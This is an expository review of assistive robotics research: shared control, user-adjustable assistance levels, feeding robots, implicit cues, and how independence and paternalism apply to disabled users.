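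Eleven people tested the method by controlling a simulated Jaco arm with a keyboard. When the goal was known to the robot, the method significantly reduced effort and error compared with no help, and did about as well as ordinary blending. When the goal was unknown to the robot, the method significantly reduced effort (p = 0.0005) and error (p = 0.005) compared with ordinary blending. In one task, people had to pour from a cup, but ordinary blending pulled them toward a known goal and prevented them from pouring.

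On these unfamiliar tasks, withdrawing help made the new method only about as good as having no help. Participants rated both conditions low for usefulness and for understanding what they wanted. Ratings improved only after participants had demonstrated each task five times and the robot had learned to help. Avoiding wrong help keeps the robot from making things worse, but it gives users little reason to want the robot.

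The robot may also stop helping with a task it knows. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that if someone steers very erratically, the robot may mistake a familiar task for a new one. A person with tremor or spasms, or one who steers with a breath switch, might therefore lose help when it would be most useful. The study doesn't show how often this would happen, since its participants were aged 20 to 30 and mostly had technical backgrounds.

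How much of this lost help is acceptable depends on how often the user does something new. Suppose, as before, that correct help saves 4 seconds and wrong help loses 12, and that the robot is always right about goals it knows. If 10% of reaches are for unknown goals, withdrawing help on all of them saves an average of 1.2 seconds per reach (0.1 × 12). Withdrawing help on all the familiar reaches would lose an average of 3.6 seconds per reach (0.9 × 4). The method therefore saves time overall as long as it mistakenly withdraws help on less than a third of familiar reaches (1.2 ÷ 3.6). If only 2% of reaches are for unknown goals, the limit is about 6%.

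A robot could reduce these mistakes by learning how erratic each person's steering normally is and allowing larger detours before it stops helping. It could also tell the user when and why it is withdrawing help. Without that explanation, a user who finds the arm suddenly harder to steer might not know whether the robot has misunderstood them or broken down.

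## Letting users set the level of assistance

How much a robot should help depends partly on how much the user minds its mistakes and how much they value steering. Both vary from person to person, and a robot can't measure them directly, so designers can let users set the assistance level themselves. In the few studies that have tried this, users chose a wide range of levels, but their choices may also have depended on the starting level and how hard it was to change.

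### Three numbers that determine assistance

Many robots help more as they become more confident about the user's goal. According to Gopinath and colleagues, three numbers are enough to describe how most of these systems increase their help:

- **Start:** the confidence at which the robot begins to help.
- **Peak:** the confidence at which its help stops increasing.
- **Maximum:** the largest share of the command that the robot can contribute.

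Between the start and the peak, the assistance level rises in a straight line:

α = maximum × (confidence − start) ÷ (peak − start)

Suppose the start is 0.3, the peak is 0.7 and the maximum is 0.6. At a confidence of 0.5, α is 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.30, so the user provides 70% of the command. At a confidence of 0.7 or higher, α is 0.6.

Few people would want to set three numbers. In the 2016 study by Gopinath and colleagues, participants instead asked an operator for more or less help, and the operator changed the numbers. A request for "more" or "less" changed each number by 0.1. A request for "a little more" changed each by 0.05, while "a little less" changed only the peak and the maximum by 0.05. If someone switched from asking for more help to asking for less, or the reverse, the step was halved to keep the setting from swinging back and forth.

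The table applies the published rules to the example.

| Request | Start | Peak | Maximum | α at confidence 0.4 | α at confidence 0.5 | α at confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| More | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| A little more | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| A little less | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
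| Less | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At medium confidence, a request for more help raises α from 0.30 to 0.53, while a request for less lowers it only to 0.25. At a confidence of 0.4, asking for less slightly increases the help, because the rule also makes help start earlier. Someone who asked for less because the robot interfered when its confidence was low could then get more interference. A simple control doesn't always do what its label suggests, although participants could try the new setting and ask again.

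### Customising assistance on request

The study included 13 uninjured people, whose average age was 26, and four men with spinal cord injuries in the neck, whose average age was 35. They used a joystick to steer a small Kinova robot arm. In one task they reached for a mug or a box, and in the other they brought a spoon to one of two bowls.

Before each task, participants tried direct teleoperation and three preset levels of assistance: minimum, medium and maximum. They then had the operator adjust the assistance until they were satisfied, which took 10 minutes on average. Adjustments started from the medium level for the first task and from the participant's earlier choice for the second. Participants then did the task three times at each of the minimum, maximum and chosen settings.

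Seventeen people each customised the assistance for two tasks, making 34 rounds in total. The setting they chose was slower than maximum assistance in 7 rounds and needed more mode switches in 14. Participants had already tried the maximum, so Gopinath and colleagues conclude that they weren't simply trying to save time or effort.

The result for time is weak evidence of this. The researchers counted a round as slower if the average time was longer by at least one standard error, which is a lenient threshold with only three trials per setting. If the two settings had been equally fast, random variation would have produced roughly six to nine such rounds out of 34. The result for mode switches is stronger if the researchers used the same margin, but they don't make clear whether they did.

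The second round of customisation provides better evidence. The uninjured participants reduced the assistance (p = 0.006), although they performed worse than on their first task. The injured participants increased it (p = 0.020), finished faster and switched modes less often. The uninjured participants may have wanted less help because they had become better at steering, and the injured ones may have wanted more because they were getting tired. The researchers didn't measure fatigue, so the study doesn't show whether fatigue makes people choose more help.

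The difference between the groups is also based on only four injured people. The researchers' statistical test can't give an exact p-value below 0.029 when it compares four values with four others, so the reported 0.020 is probably slightly too low.

Gopinath and colleagues also report that customisation made injured participants' times statistically equivalent to uninjured participants' times. The two groups' times differed significantly under maximum assistance (p = 0.027) but not under the settings participants chose (p = 0.096). With so few injured participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

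### A dial for the assistance level

Gopinath's participants could change the assistance only between tasks, and someone else had to do it for them. Collier and colleagues gave 24 people a dial that let them set α anywhere from 0 to 1 at any time. Participants steered a robotic arm to grasp a thin water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The golf ball required more careful alignment. A screen showed the current assistance level, and the dial started at 0.5 on every attempt. After practising, each person made eight recorded attempts. The researchers told them that it didn't matter how long they took.

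The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the attempts, near 1 in 20.3%, and 0 in 4.7%. Participants therefore chose nearly full assistance about four times as often as none, although they had no reason to hurry and people in the same study felt less agency at high assistance levels. But even at α = 1, they still controlled when and how fast the arm moved.

These are percentages of attempts, and each participant made eight, so as few as five participants could account for all the attempts near full assistance, and as few as two for all the attempts without any.

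In about 128 attempts, two thirds of the total, participants didn't adjust the dial while steering. Only 15.6% of attempts included a change large enough for most people to notice. But participants could also set the dial before they started, and they didn't always leave it at 0.5. Its average was near 0.5 in only about 103 attempts, so in at least 25 of the 128 without adjustment, the participant must have chosen a different level beforehand and kept it.

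### Default settings and the effort of choosing

Users may keep a default setting because they like it, don't care, take it as a recommendation, or find it too much trouble to change. Collier and colleagues set the default to 0.5 to avoid favouring either direct teleoperation or full autonomy, but they acknowledge that this may have biased participants toward the middle.

Researchers could test whether the default influences the level people choose by starting the dial at 0.2 for half the attempts and 0.8 for the other half. If people prefer 0.5, they should turn the dial toward it from both directions. If they finish at averages of 0.25 and 0.75, most of the original difference of 0.6 would remain, and the default would have largely determined their choice.

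Collier and colleagues also suggest that the mental effort of using the dial discouraged people from adjusting it during a task. People also had little to gain from adjusting it, because the dial returned to 0.5 every time. Suppose it takes three seconds to find a better setting, which then saves one second per reach. If the dial resets after each reach, the user loses two seconds with every adjustment, but if it stays where the user left it, the user saves time overall from the fourth reach onwards.

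Changing the level of assistance would take more effort for many people who need an assistive arm. Someone who steers with a head array or a breath switch may have no spare movement for a dial, so the setting would have to be in another mode or menu. They could ask a carer to change it, much as Gopinath's participants asked the operator, but they would then depend on someone else to control their own robot.

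A continuous dial may also be more precise than users need. Most of Collier's participants noticed a difference of 0.2 in α but not one of 0.1. Six presets, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, might therefore give users nearly all the settings they could tell apart.

### Choosing among presets

Users can also preset more than the robot's share of the steering. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) tested this with robotic arms that brought an empty spoon to a person's mouth or put a shoe or jacket on them. The robots did these tasks by themselves, but users chose beforehand how fast the robot should move, how often it should speak, and one option specific to the task, such as how close the spoon should come.

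Thirty non-disabled adults experienced each of three tasks twice. In two tasks, the robot used their chosen settings once and different settings the other time. In the remaining task, it never used their chosen settings. In 72% of cases, participants correctly judged whether and when the robot had followed their choices, significantly more often than by guessing.

They also tended to agree that using their preferences made the interaction more pleasant, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 in the tasks where the robot had done so once. But the question was leading, because it asked whether they agreed with that statement. There is better evidence that people can recognise the effect of a few simple choices even if they have never seen the robot do the task.

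Presets like these let people who can't steer a robot at all influence how it moves, but the robot won't necessarily follow their choices. The software that Canal and colleagues used could sometimes override these preferences. For instance, the robot might tell someone who had asked it not to speak that it would hold the spoon still and wait.

### Switching control on and off

Users can also switch between steering the robot themselves and letting it move by itself, so the assistance level α is always either 0 or 1. This avoids the in-between directions that blending produces. The robot follows the user exactly when they steer, and when it moves by itself, there is no user command for it to conflict with.

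*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center et al., 2025) compared switching with a form of shared autonomy for a telepresence robot, a mobile robot with a camera that lets someone explore a distant place. With switching, the robot drove itself until the user took over steering. With shared autonomy, the robot always drove, but the user could ask it to shift its path left or right, and its software then looked for a safe route close to the one the user had indicated. In an earlier version, the robot returned to its own plan as soon as users stopped intervening, and they felt they were fighting it.

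Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and guided a simulated robot through a forest, with a one-second delay in their commands. They had to avoid toxic waste that the robot couldn't detect. Twenty people completed the first experiment, and another twenty completed a second one in which they also had to identify animals. Each person tried both methods.

| Measure | First experiment: switching | First experiment: shared autonomy | Second experiment: switching | Second experiment: shared autonomy |
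|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 50.9 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| Time in seconds | 287 | 283 | 335 | 324 |
| Average rating of felt control | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| People who preferred it | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

None of these differences was significant, and a further analysis favoured no difference for nearly every comparison of workload, performance and ratings. People who preferred switching said it was simpler, gave them more control or caused less motion sickness. Those who preferred shared autonomy said it took less effort and was easier to use with the delay.

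An even split can mean that people don't care which method they use, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Kalliokoski and colleagues had participants pick one method, so the split alone can't show which is true. The reasons participants gave suggest that at least some had real preferences, in which case offering both methods would be better than choosing one for everyone. A personality questionnaire about how much control people believe they have over their lives did not predict which method they preferred, so it may be simpler to let users try both.

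We can't tell from the study how switching compares with blending on a robotic arm. Its shared autonomy changed the robot's route rather than mixing two steering commands, so participants didn't have an arm pulling against their joystick. The researchers also didn't recruit people who need assistive robots.

### Customising a feeding robot in and out of the home

Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot offers both presets and switching. Users can change where the arm waits, how close it comes to the mouth and how fast it approaches. They can choose which steps need their permission and which the robot starts by itself. They can also take over and steer the arm with on-screen buttons.

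Nanavati and colleagues first tested the robot on a university campus with six people who need help to eat, including the man who later used it at home. They turned off direct steering and almost all customisation, partly because their community collaborators had advised that people focus on a device's main features at first. Users could still pause the robot, retry a movement or choose the food again. Users resolved 47 of the 71 unexpected problems this way, and researchers resolved the other 24. One person accounted for 22 of the 47, mostly by closing pop-ups on his phone, so the overall success rate somewhat overstates how well users could solve problems themselves. Another participant had researchers change the angle of the fork because it kept dropping strawberries.

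At home, the man could change all the settings, and he used them at every meal. He alternated between days in bed and days in his wheelchair, and the light and the position of the plate also varied. Before eating, he checked the arm's positions and adjusted them, for instance to keep the arm away from his laptop. After each change, he tried the movement to see what the new setting did.

When bad lighting made the robot unreliable at finding his face, he steered the fork to his mouth himself. This could take many small movements, so he changed the arm's resting position to one where turning a single joint would bring the fork straight to his mouth. The researchers had not anticipated this workaround, which reduced the steering to one button.

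He also combined his own steering with the robot's movements to pick up food. Sometimes he moved the arm to a better starting position and let the robot do the rest. At other times he let the robot bring the fork above the food, then paused it and finished the job himself. He said that if the robot had kept failing, he would have wanted it to stop and "just give me regular control".

But he didn't want to control everything. When the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he said, "Totally automate that. Just the thought of it makes my head hurt." He also pointed out that if setting up the robot took too long, his caregivers might reasonably decide to feed him instead. Extra settings can therefore take up other people's time too.

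This man used direct steering mainly to recover from problems. The robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in five of the ten meals, and brought at least 80% to his mouth by itself in six. Collier's participants had less reason to change the assistance level, because their robot always had the correct goal and a clear path to it. They might have used the dial more if the robot had sometimes failed. But the home results come from one person, who had helped design the system and used it with researchers present, so other users might make fewer adjustments.

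### Small adjustments and willingness to use help

Even a small amount of control may make people more willing to accept help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied this with forecasts in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Algorithm aversion means that people tend to refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model whose predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. One group had to use all of the model's predictions or none of them. Another could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 predictions. A fourth saw the model's predictions and could use them as they liked.

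People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its predictions, and this made their predictions more accurate. In another study, how much they could modify the predictions made little difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily greater control.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with 280 people predicting demand for rental bikes. Participants were significantly more likely to use a model if they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. Charts showing how the model worked had no significant effect on whether they used it.

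This suggests that robot designers could compromise by letting users adjust α within a limited range, which might make them more willing to use the help while preserving most of its benefits. Suppose full assistance saves 10 seconds per reach and half of users accept it, so the average saving across all users is 5 seconds. If users' adjustments reduce the saving to 7 seconds but 80% now accept the help, the average rises to 5.6 seconds.

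But adjusting a forecast is a single decision, while steering a robotic arm is continuous and physical. People who are satisfied with changing a forecast by 10 percentiles may want more than a tenth of the control over an arm.

### Whether users choose well

One objection to letting users choose is that they may choose badly. They may overestimate how well they steer, as people in economic experiments overestimated how good their guesses were. They may keep a poor default, or settle after ten minutes on a level that doesn't suit them a month later. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments made an algorithm's forecasts worse.

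Users' adjustments can also help. In the bike-rental study, 68 of the 280 participants predicted demand better than the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that seeing the predictions helped people spot and correct the model's weaknesses. Similarly, the man using the feeding robot at home took over when it couldn't find his face.

Users also know things about themselves that an engineer doesn't. Suppose a reach takes 40 seconds with maximum assistance and 46 seconds with the setting a user has chosen. If the user values the extra control more than the six seconds lost, they have still chosen well. For this reason, Gopinath and colleagues had users look for the best setting themselves instead of trying to write a formula for what users want.

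Taken too far, this argument implies that users can never choose the wrong setting, because whichever one they pick counts as best for them. Their choice shows what they value only if they know what they are giving up and would choose the same setting from a different starting point. Gopinath's participants had tried maximum assistance, so they had some idea of what they were giving up. Neither Gopinath's study nor Collier's had participants repeat the choice from different starting points for the same task.

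To separate mistakes from preferences, researchers could ask users to estimate how long a reach takes at each level of assistance, then show them the real times. Users who then switch to more assistance had probably misjudged the trade-off, while those who keep the slower setting probably value the control.

The risk of a bad choice also depends on what the user can change. A poor assistance level usually wastes some time, and the user can change the level back. Designers can keep a fixed limit where a mistake could cause injury. For example, the feeding robot's menu lets users set its speed near the mouth, but not the 1-newton force limit that stops the arm as it approaches the face.

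Some users will never change the settings, so they need a good default. Gopinath's results suggest that no single level will suit everyone. An occupational therapist could help each new owner try several levels and save the one they prefer, then repeat this after a few weeks of practice. Robots could also adjust themselves by watching for cues such as chewing or signs of discomfort. This would spare users the effort of choosing but give them less control.

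## Staying in control while the robot acts on its own

Even when a robot does all the steering, its user can influence what it does. The user can decide beforehand how the robot will do a task, or the robot can adjust to what the user is doing while it works.

### Robots that users program themselves

Yang and colleagues surveyed 21 young adults about a robot that learns a task from the user's demonstrations and then does it by itself. The survey compared this user-programmed robot with one the user steers, one that is fully autonomous and one that a hired professional operates remotely.

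Participants rated six statements about each robot, covering topics such as control, predictability and responsibility. On a scale from 1 to 5, the statistical model predicts an average agency rating of 3.4 for the user-steered robot, 2.5 for the user-programmed one, 1.5 for the fully autonomous one and 1.4 for the professionally operated one.

Letting users program the robot recovered about half of the agency they lost with full autonomy. Participants expected to have some agency over this robot, but clearly less than if they steered it, and their rating of 2.5 was below the midpoint of the scale. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that people can keep their sense of agency over a robot that acts by itself, provided they program it.

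The researchers also conclude that involving a third party lowers agency more than autonomous action does, but their baseline is the user-steered robot. For a robot that already acts by itself, having the manufacturer program it instead of the user lowered ratings by only about one point, roughly as much as autonomous action did. Ratings were also 1.25 points higher among people whose comments showed trust in the third party, which would put the professionally operated robot about level with the user-programmed one.

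The descriptions differ in more than who programs the robot. If users were unhappy with the robot they had taught, they could take over with a controller, while the fully autonomous robot could start tasks that nobody had asked for. The one-point gap between the two robots might therefore come partly or wholly from the controller. One participant liked the user-programmed robot because they could teach it, test it "and also correct it remotely".

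### How risk changes the preferred robot

Participants also ranked the four robots for eight household tasks. The analysis covers six, because the researchers dropped two that had confused people.

The fully autonomous and user-programmed robots were the most popular for watering plants and fetching the mail while the user was away. Participants most often put the user-steered robot first for feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother. The user-steered robot was the overwhelming first choice for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching prescribed medication after surgery, and the fully autonomous robot came last for both. As Yang and colleagues had predicted, participants preferred more user control when the risk was higher.

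The tasks also differed in ways besides risk. Some people wanted a human, even a stranger, to operate the robot that kept their mother company, and one compared the dog-feeding robot to a pet sitter. For the mail task, over a third of participants worried about security or didn't trust an operator to see their packages and address.

People who wanted to steer the robot in risky situations mostly said they wanted to get the right result. One wrote, "I only trust myself here." That reasoning may not apply to people who find a robot hard to steer. If someone needs dozens of mode switches to pick up a cup, the robot might be more likely to drop a medicine bottle when they steer it than when they have programmed it. A few participants ranked the user-steered robot lower because they doubted their ability to control it.

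These findings are based on written scenarios, and the participants did not use the robots. The researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach at an American university, and 18 of the 21 participants were women. They acknowledge that disabled people's preferences may differ.

### Programming a feeding robot at home

In *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), two disabled people reprogrammed a real robot, a Kinova arm that could feed them, hold a drink with a straw and wipe their mouth. They typed or spoke a request, such as "Feed me as fast as you can", and a language model turned it into changes to the robot's program. The software then checked the changes for safety and described the result in plain words.

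Users could add only three kinds of step to the robot's program (pause, wait for a gesture, and retract the arm), and could change settings such as speed only within fixed ranges. Even so, the system could handle 36 of the 46 types of request that the researchers had collected from 21 people who need help with eating.

The two users, who also co-wrote the paper, each ate three meals with the robot in their own homes. Both said it gave them more control over the meal and more independence than their professional caregivers did. Neither compared it with steering the arm or with a robot they couldn't program, so the comparison with caregivers doesn't show how much the programming contributed.

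People who program a robot control it only if they can find out what their instructions have changed. One user with multiple sclerosis asked to signal the end of a sip by pressing a button, but the language model also applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper. The user discovered this by asking the system how it ended each action, and after several attempts wrote a request precise enough to fix it.

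Software that helps people program robots also involves a trade-off between help and control. In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) had 32 people test a tool that lets users specify as much of a task as they like, from a broad goal to individual checkpoints. A planner fills in the rest and displays the plan before the robot runs it. Showing the plan matters because people don't always want software to fill the gaps. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (2024), some participants liked the common-sense assumptions that the software added to their programs, while others felt that they had lost control of the program. Even among the seven participants who knew no programming language, only one appreciated this help. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) likewise warns that people may refuse automated help if it means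 giving up control over what they are specifying.

### Robots that respond to natural behaviour

Programming a robot takes effort, and users have to do it before they know exactly what they will want. Gupta and colleagues propose "implicit control", in which the robot acts by itself but adjusts to the user's natural behaviour instead of waiting for commands. Their two examples are the sensor-timed feeding robot, which 17 people used (two of them with motor impairments), and the face-reading one, which 26 non-disabled people used.

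The shares of relevant responses that described a feeling of control, 11 of 15 and 13 of 15, are less impressive than they look. The shares exclude responses that didn't address control, so at most half of the 26 people who used the face-reading robot described feeling in control. The researchers hadn't asked them about it. In each study, one person sorted the comments, starting from themes the team expected to find.

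The category is also broad. It includes a remark that the robot "respected my boundaries", which could equally describe considerate behaviour rather than user control. Gupta and colleagues define the sense of control as the perception that one's behaviour meaningfully influences the robot, but a person can influence a robot without being able to overrule it.

The ratings collected by Padmanabha and colleagues are better evidence. After eating in company, their 15 non-disabled participants rated the statement "I felt in control of the robot with this method" from 1 to 7. The sensors and opening the mouth to request each bite both averaged 5.1, significantly higher than the timer's 3.3.

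Although the average ratings were identical, six people felt more in control with the sensors, four felt more in control when they opened their mouths, and five rated both the same. One of the six explained that you couldn't really change your mind after opening your mouth, whereas with the sensors you could stop the spoon at any time. A robot that accepts no commands can evidently feel as controllable as one that waits for a signal, at least to people trying it for a few bites.

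### Feeling in control of a robot that misreads you

The main objection to implicit control is that users may feel in control without actually having control. The difference is hard to notice while the robot interprets their cues correctly, but it becomes clear when the robot misreads a cue and they have no direct way to correct it.

This happened even in short sessions. One participant sometimes wanted to wait for the other person to finish talking before taking a bite, but people sit still and silent both when they are listening and when they are ready to eat. Another pointed out that the only way to refuse food was to talk, chew or pretend to chew. Pretending to chew is in effect a command, and it is much more awkward than pressing a button. A third complained of having to stay "unnaturally still" to get any food.

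The robot may often misread when people want it to move. Padmanabha and colleagues tested their software on recordings of six people who had moved the robot themselves by holding down a button. At the default setting, the software's decisions to advance or stop matched theirs 67% of the time, compared with 40% for a robot that never stops. The mismatches overstate the problem, since people are often happy to be fed at any of several moments, and the researchers warn against treating the figure as a measure of good timing. But the result suggests that a robot can make people feel in control even if it often moves when they would have stopped it, or stops when they would have moved it.

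That may be harmless when the user is only waiting a few seconds for a spoonful of rice, but it isn't when the user is about to cough. A designer could also conclude from high ratings for felt control that a stop button is unnecessary, when the ratings show only that the users in the study rarely needed one.

### Users whose movements are atypical

The sensor software is more likely to misread disabled users, because it was trained on data from 14 people without motor impairments. The researchers strapped these participants into a wheelchair to restrict their movement, but that doesn't reproduce a tremor or a spasm.

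Suppose a user is hungry, but their tremor makes the software predict that the next bite is 7 seconds away. The default threshold is 6 seconds, so the fork doesn't move. Raising the threshold to 8 seconds makes the fork move. But if the same user turns their head away to refuse a bite, and the software again predicts 7 seconds, the fork will now keep coming. Adjusting the threshold can't help if the software gives the same prediction for a tremor and a refusal.

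Something similar happened with the robot that Jenamani and colleagues tested. By default, users nodded to signal that they had finished drinking or wiping their mouth. When the user with multiple sclerosis leaned forward to take a sip, their head tipped down, and the robot detected a nod and moved away too soon. The user solved the problem by switching to a button.

The opposite error occurred when a woman with multiple sclerosis used the sensor-timed robot. She told Padmanabha and colleagues that she had once moved her head and the robot "didn't listen", perhaps because the movement was too slight. Her assertive setting also made the robot less likely to stop. The missed cue didn't bother her, and she gave that session the highest possible rating for control. It may well not have mattered, but the rating alone would not have revealed it.

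### Adding an explicit override

A natural solution is to let the robot read cues but give the user an explicit override. Gupta and colleagues mention this but didn't test it. They describe no override for the face-reading robot, and Padmanabha and colleagues describe none for their 15 non-disabled participants. Their two disabled participants did have one, because they used the arm developed by Jenamani and colleagues, which always gives the user an emergency-stop button.

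An emergency stop protects the user from a dangerous movement, but it is a poor way to correct a misread cue because it puts the whole robot into a safety state when the user may only want to delay a bite. The woman with multiple sclerosis thought the sensors read cues better than caregivers who were watching television, but she could tell a caregiver to look out for her chewing. A comparable override for the robot would have to let the user at least delay a bite and ask for one. One non-disabled participant suggested a hybrid in which opening the mouth would call the spoon and the sensors could then slow or stop it on the way.

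An override also takes attention if the robot continues unless the user objects. During a meal with company, one of Jenamani's users had set a 100-second countdown before the robot went on to the next bite. The user kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and planned to set a much longer one next time. But having to request every action can also be a problem. Another person interviewed for the project said that pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen made them feel they were no longer in control.

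The two approaches can be combined by letting users program the cues. The other user in the home study, who has a spinal cord injury, wanted to signal for food by opening their mouth, but an ordinary open-mouth detector would have reacted to talking. The user recorded a few examples of holding their mouth open continuously, and a language model wrote a detector for that gesture. Users can test a new detector with an empty gripper before the robot brings a fork to their face. For people with atypical movements, this seems more promising than software trained on other people, because they can show the robot what their own movements mean.

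Users still have to remember which gesture the robot is waiting for, and Jenamani and colleagues found that both users often forgot over several days. The user with the spinal cord injury couldn't check the screen while the wiper was at their mouth, and suggested a small display on the gripper or a way to ask the robot, "what am I supposed to do right now?"

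## Independence and self-determination of disabled users

Independence can mean doing things unaided, or it can mean deciding what happens and how, no matter who does the physical work. Someone who programs a feeding robot and then lets it work is independent in the second sense, because they have decided how the meal will go even though the robot moves the fork.

### The two meanings

In the independent living movement, disabled people campaign for self-determination and equal opportunities. According to Adolf Ratzka's *What is Independent Living* (2003), independent living means having the same choices and control in everyday life that non-disabled people have. He says it doesn't mean doing everything by oneself or living in isolation.

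Ratzka, who used assistance himself, points out that nobody manages alone. People who lack the time or knowledge to repair their cars take them to a mechanic, and they get more done that way. A disabled person who delegates dressing to an assistant is doing the same thing.

In *Personal Assistance* (1989), Ratzka complains that rehabilitation professionals teach people to see help from another person as a last resort and a sign of failure. Some of their clients therefore spend all morning washing and dressing, then rest for the other half of the day so they have the strength to go to bed. Ratzka calls this false independence because it leaves no time or energy for a job or politics. He also mentions medical evidence, without giving details, that overexertion wears out people's remaining muscles and ligaments.

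The same could be true of someone who takes 45 minutes to steer a piece of fruit to their mouth, but Ratzka's argument doesn't show that this person is making a mistake. If independence means deciding for oneself, people are as free to steer the robot arm as to hand the job over. The popcorn participants who associated the joystick with independence may have learned to see help as failure, or they may have enjoyed steering.

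Writing about long-term care in 1988, Bart Collopy examined six contrasts within the idea of autonomy, including the one between decisional autonomy (making one's own decisions) and executional autonomy (carrying them out). As Maitland (2012) explains in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, frail older people often have decisional autonomy without executional autonomy, and Collopy warned that others may mistake their physical frailty for cognitive frailty. Families and professionals then overrule people who are able to decide for themselves.

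The distinction also affects what other people should do. *Autonomies in Interaction* gives the example of someone who needs rehabilitation to walk again after a spinal injury. Others should help restore this person's lost function while respecting the person's decisions as they would anyone else's. A robotic arm can replace some of the lost function, but the injury is no reason for its designers to take over the person's decisions as well.

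### Directing an assistant and directing a robot

Suppose a woman with tetraplegia tells her assistant to make soup, go easy on the salt and serve it at seven. She has almost no executional autonomy over the cooking, because she depends on the assistant to do it. But she is still independent in the sense that she makes all the decisions, which is called decisional autonomy.

In the Independent Living Institute's *Towards an operational definition of Personal Assistance* (1997), Ratzka sets out the independent living movement's standard for personal assistance, which is that the user must decide who works, on which tasks, when, where and how. Users therefore need the power to recruit, train, schedule, supervise and, if necessary, fire their assistants. He adds that people with learning or mental disabilities will need support to do this.

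If an agency instead sends a worker of its own choosing at half past five, with a fixed list of tasks, the woman does as much of the cooking as before but loses most of the decisions. She is less independent only in the second sense of the word.

Robots complicate the first meaning, because "unaided" can mean without another person or without a machine. A user who steers a robotic arm to a cup needs no other person at that moment, but couldn't reach the cup without the arm. The table compares four arrangements.

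| Arrangement | Who does the physical work | Who chooses the task | Who chooses the time | Who chooses the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant employed by the user | Assistant | User | User | User |
| Worker sent by an agency | Worker | Mostly the agency | Agency | Agency or worker |
| Robotic arm under direct teleoperation | Arm, steered by the user | User | User | User |
| Feeding robot that waits for a request | Robot | User | User | Mostly the software |

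People who have a human assistant can evidently direct their own lives without steering the assistant's hands. But a robot differs from an assistant in ways that matter for self-determination. An assistant can follow an unexpected instruction, such as "smaller pieces, and not while I'm talking", whereas a robot can follow only the kinds of instruction its designers have allowed for. The user trains the assistant, but a company has usually trained the robot. An assistant is also easier to replace than an expensive robotic arm.

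Users may steer a robot because it can't follow the instructions they want to give. If a robot can follow "bring the cup" but not "tilt it a little", a user who cares about the tilt has to use the joystick. They want to steer so that they can decide how the cup arrives. A robot that could follow more detailed instructions would satisfy this user, but not one who wants to do the pouring.

### The interdependence view

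Independence is about what one person can do or decide. In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Bennett, Brady and Branham look at what people do together. They argue that access is often collaborative and that disabled people contribute more to it than others recognise. At a meal, for instance, someone eating with a caregiver's help shows when they are ready and times their bites to fit the conversation.

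In a talk on the same theme, Branham gives the example of a wearable device that guides a blind person through an airport. Because it replaces a sighted guide, the device is an improvement if the aim is for the traveller to act without help. But Branham's research suggests that disabled people often want collaboration for its own sake as well as for what it achieves. A designer who aims only at independence may not notice that the traveller has also lost a companion.

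Ratzka would agree that everyone depends on other people, but in his model the user is the boss and the assistant is an employee. The interdependence view also covers friends and partners, who help each other without one employing the other. People may want different relationships for different tasks, such as a friend's help at dinner and a paid assistant's help in the bathroom.

Designers could turn interdependence into a new ideal that disabled people have to live up to, even though some people very much want to do without helpers. *Welfare Technologies and Ageing Bodies* describes an older woman, Emily, who finds it very important to take care of herself without home-care assistants. Bennett and colleagues guard against this danger by presenting interdependence as a complement to independence and as one possible approach, not a prescription.

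The evidence is also limited. Kameswaran, Robinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Help and The Social Construction of Access* that research on interdependence had come only from the Global North. They studied how people with visual impairments in India find their way indoors. Like the airport example, their study is about navigation, so it is less clear how well the interdependence view fits people who need physical help several times a day.

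### Ableist paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices against their will for their own good. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, argue that assistive robots can build it into disabled people's daily lives. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Paternalism may be necessary when someone can't decide, for example because they are unconscious.
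2. Disabled people experience it far more often than that, because others assume that they need help, or don't know what they want, just because they are disabled. This is ableist paternalism.
3. Designers, clinicians, funders and relatives all influence what a robot is for and how it behaves. They may share these assumptions, and they often have more power than the user.
4. The assumptions can therefore shape the robot's purpose and behaviour.
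5. The robot can then interfere with the user directly. A robotic wheelchair, for instance, can override where its user wants to go.

Ghosh and colleagues call the result "robot-mediated" paternalism because a robot has no benevolent intentions of its own. The people who designed the robot are responsible for the paternalism.

One example is María, an older woman who lives alone after a stroke that affected her memory, vision and balance. She refuses a nurse and doesn't want to move to assisted living. Her son, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want that either. Imposing the robot on her would be paternalistic, and so would each alert it sent without her consent.

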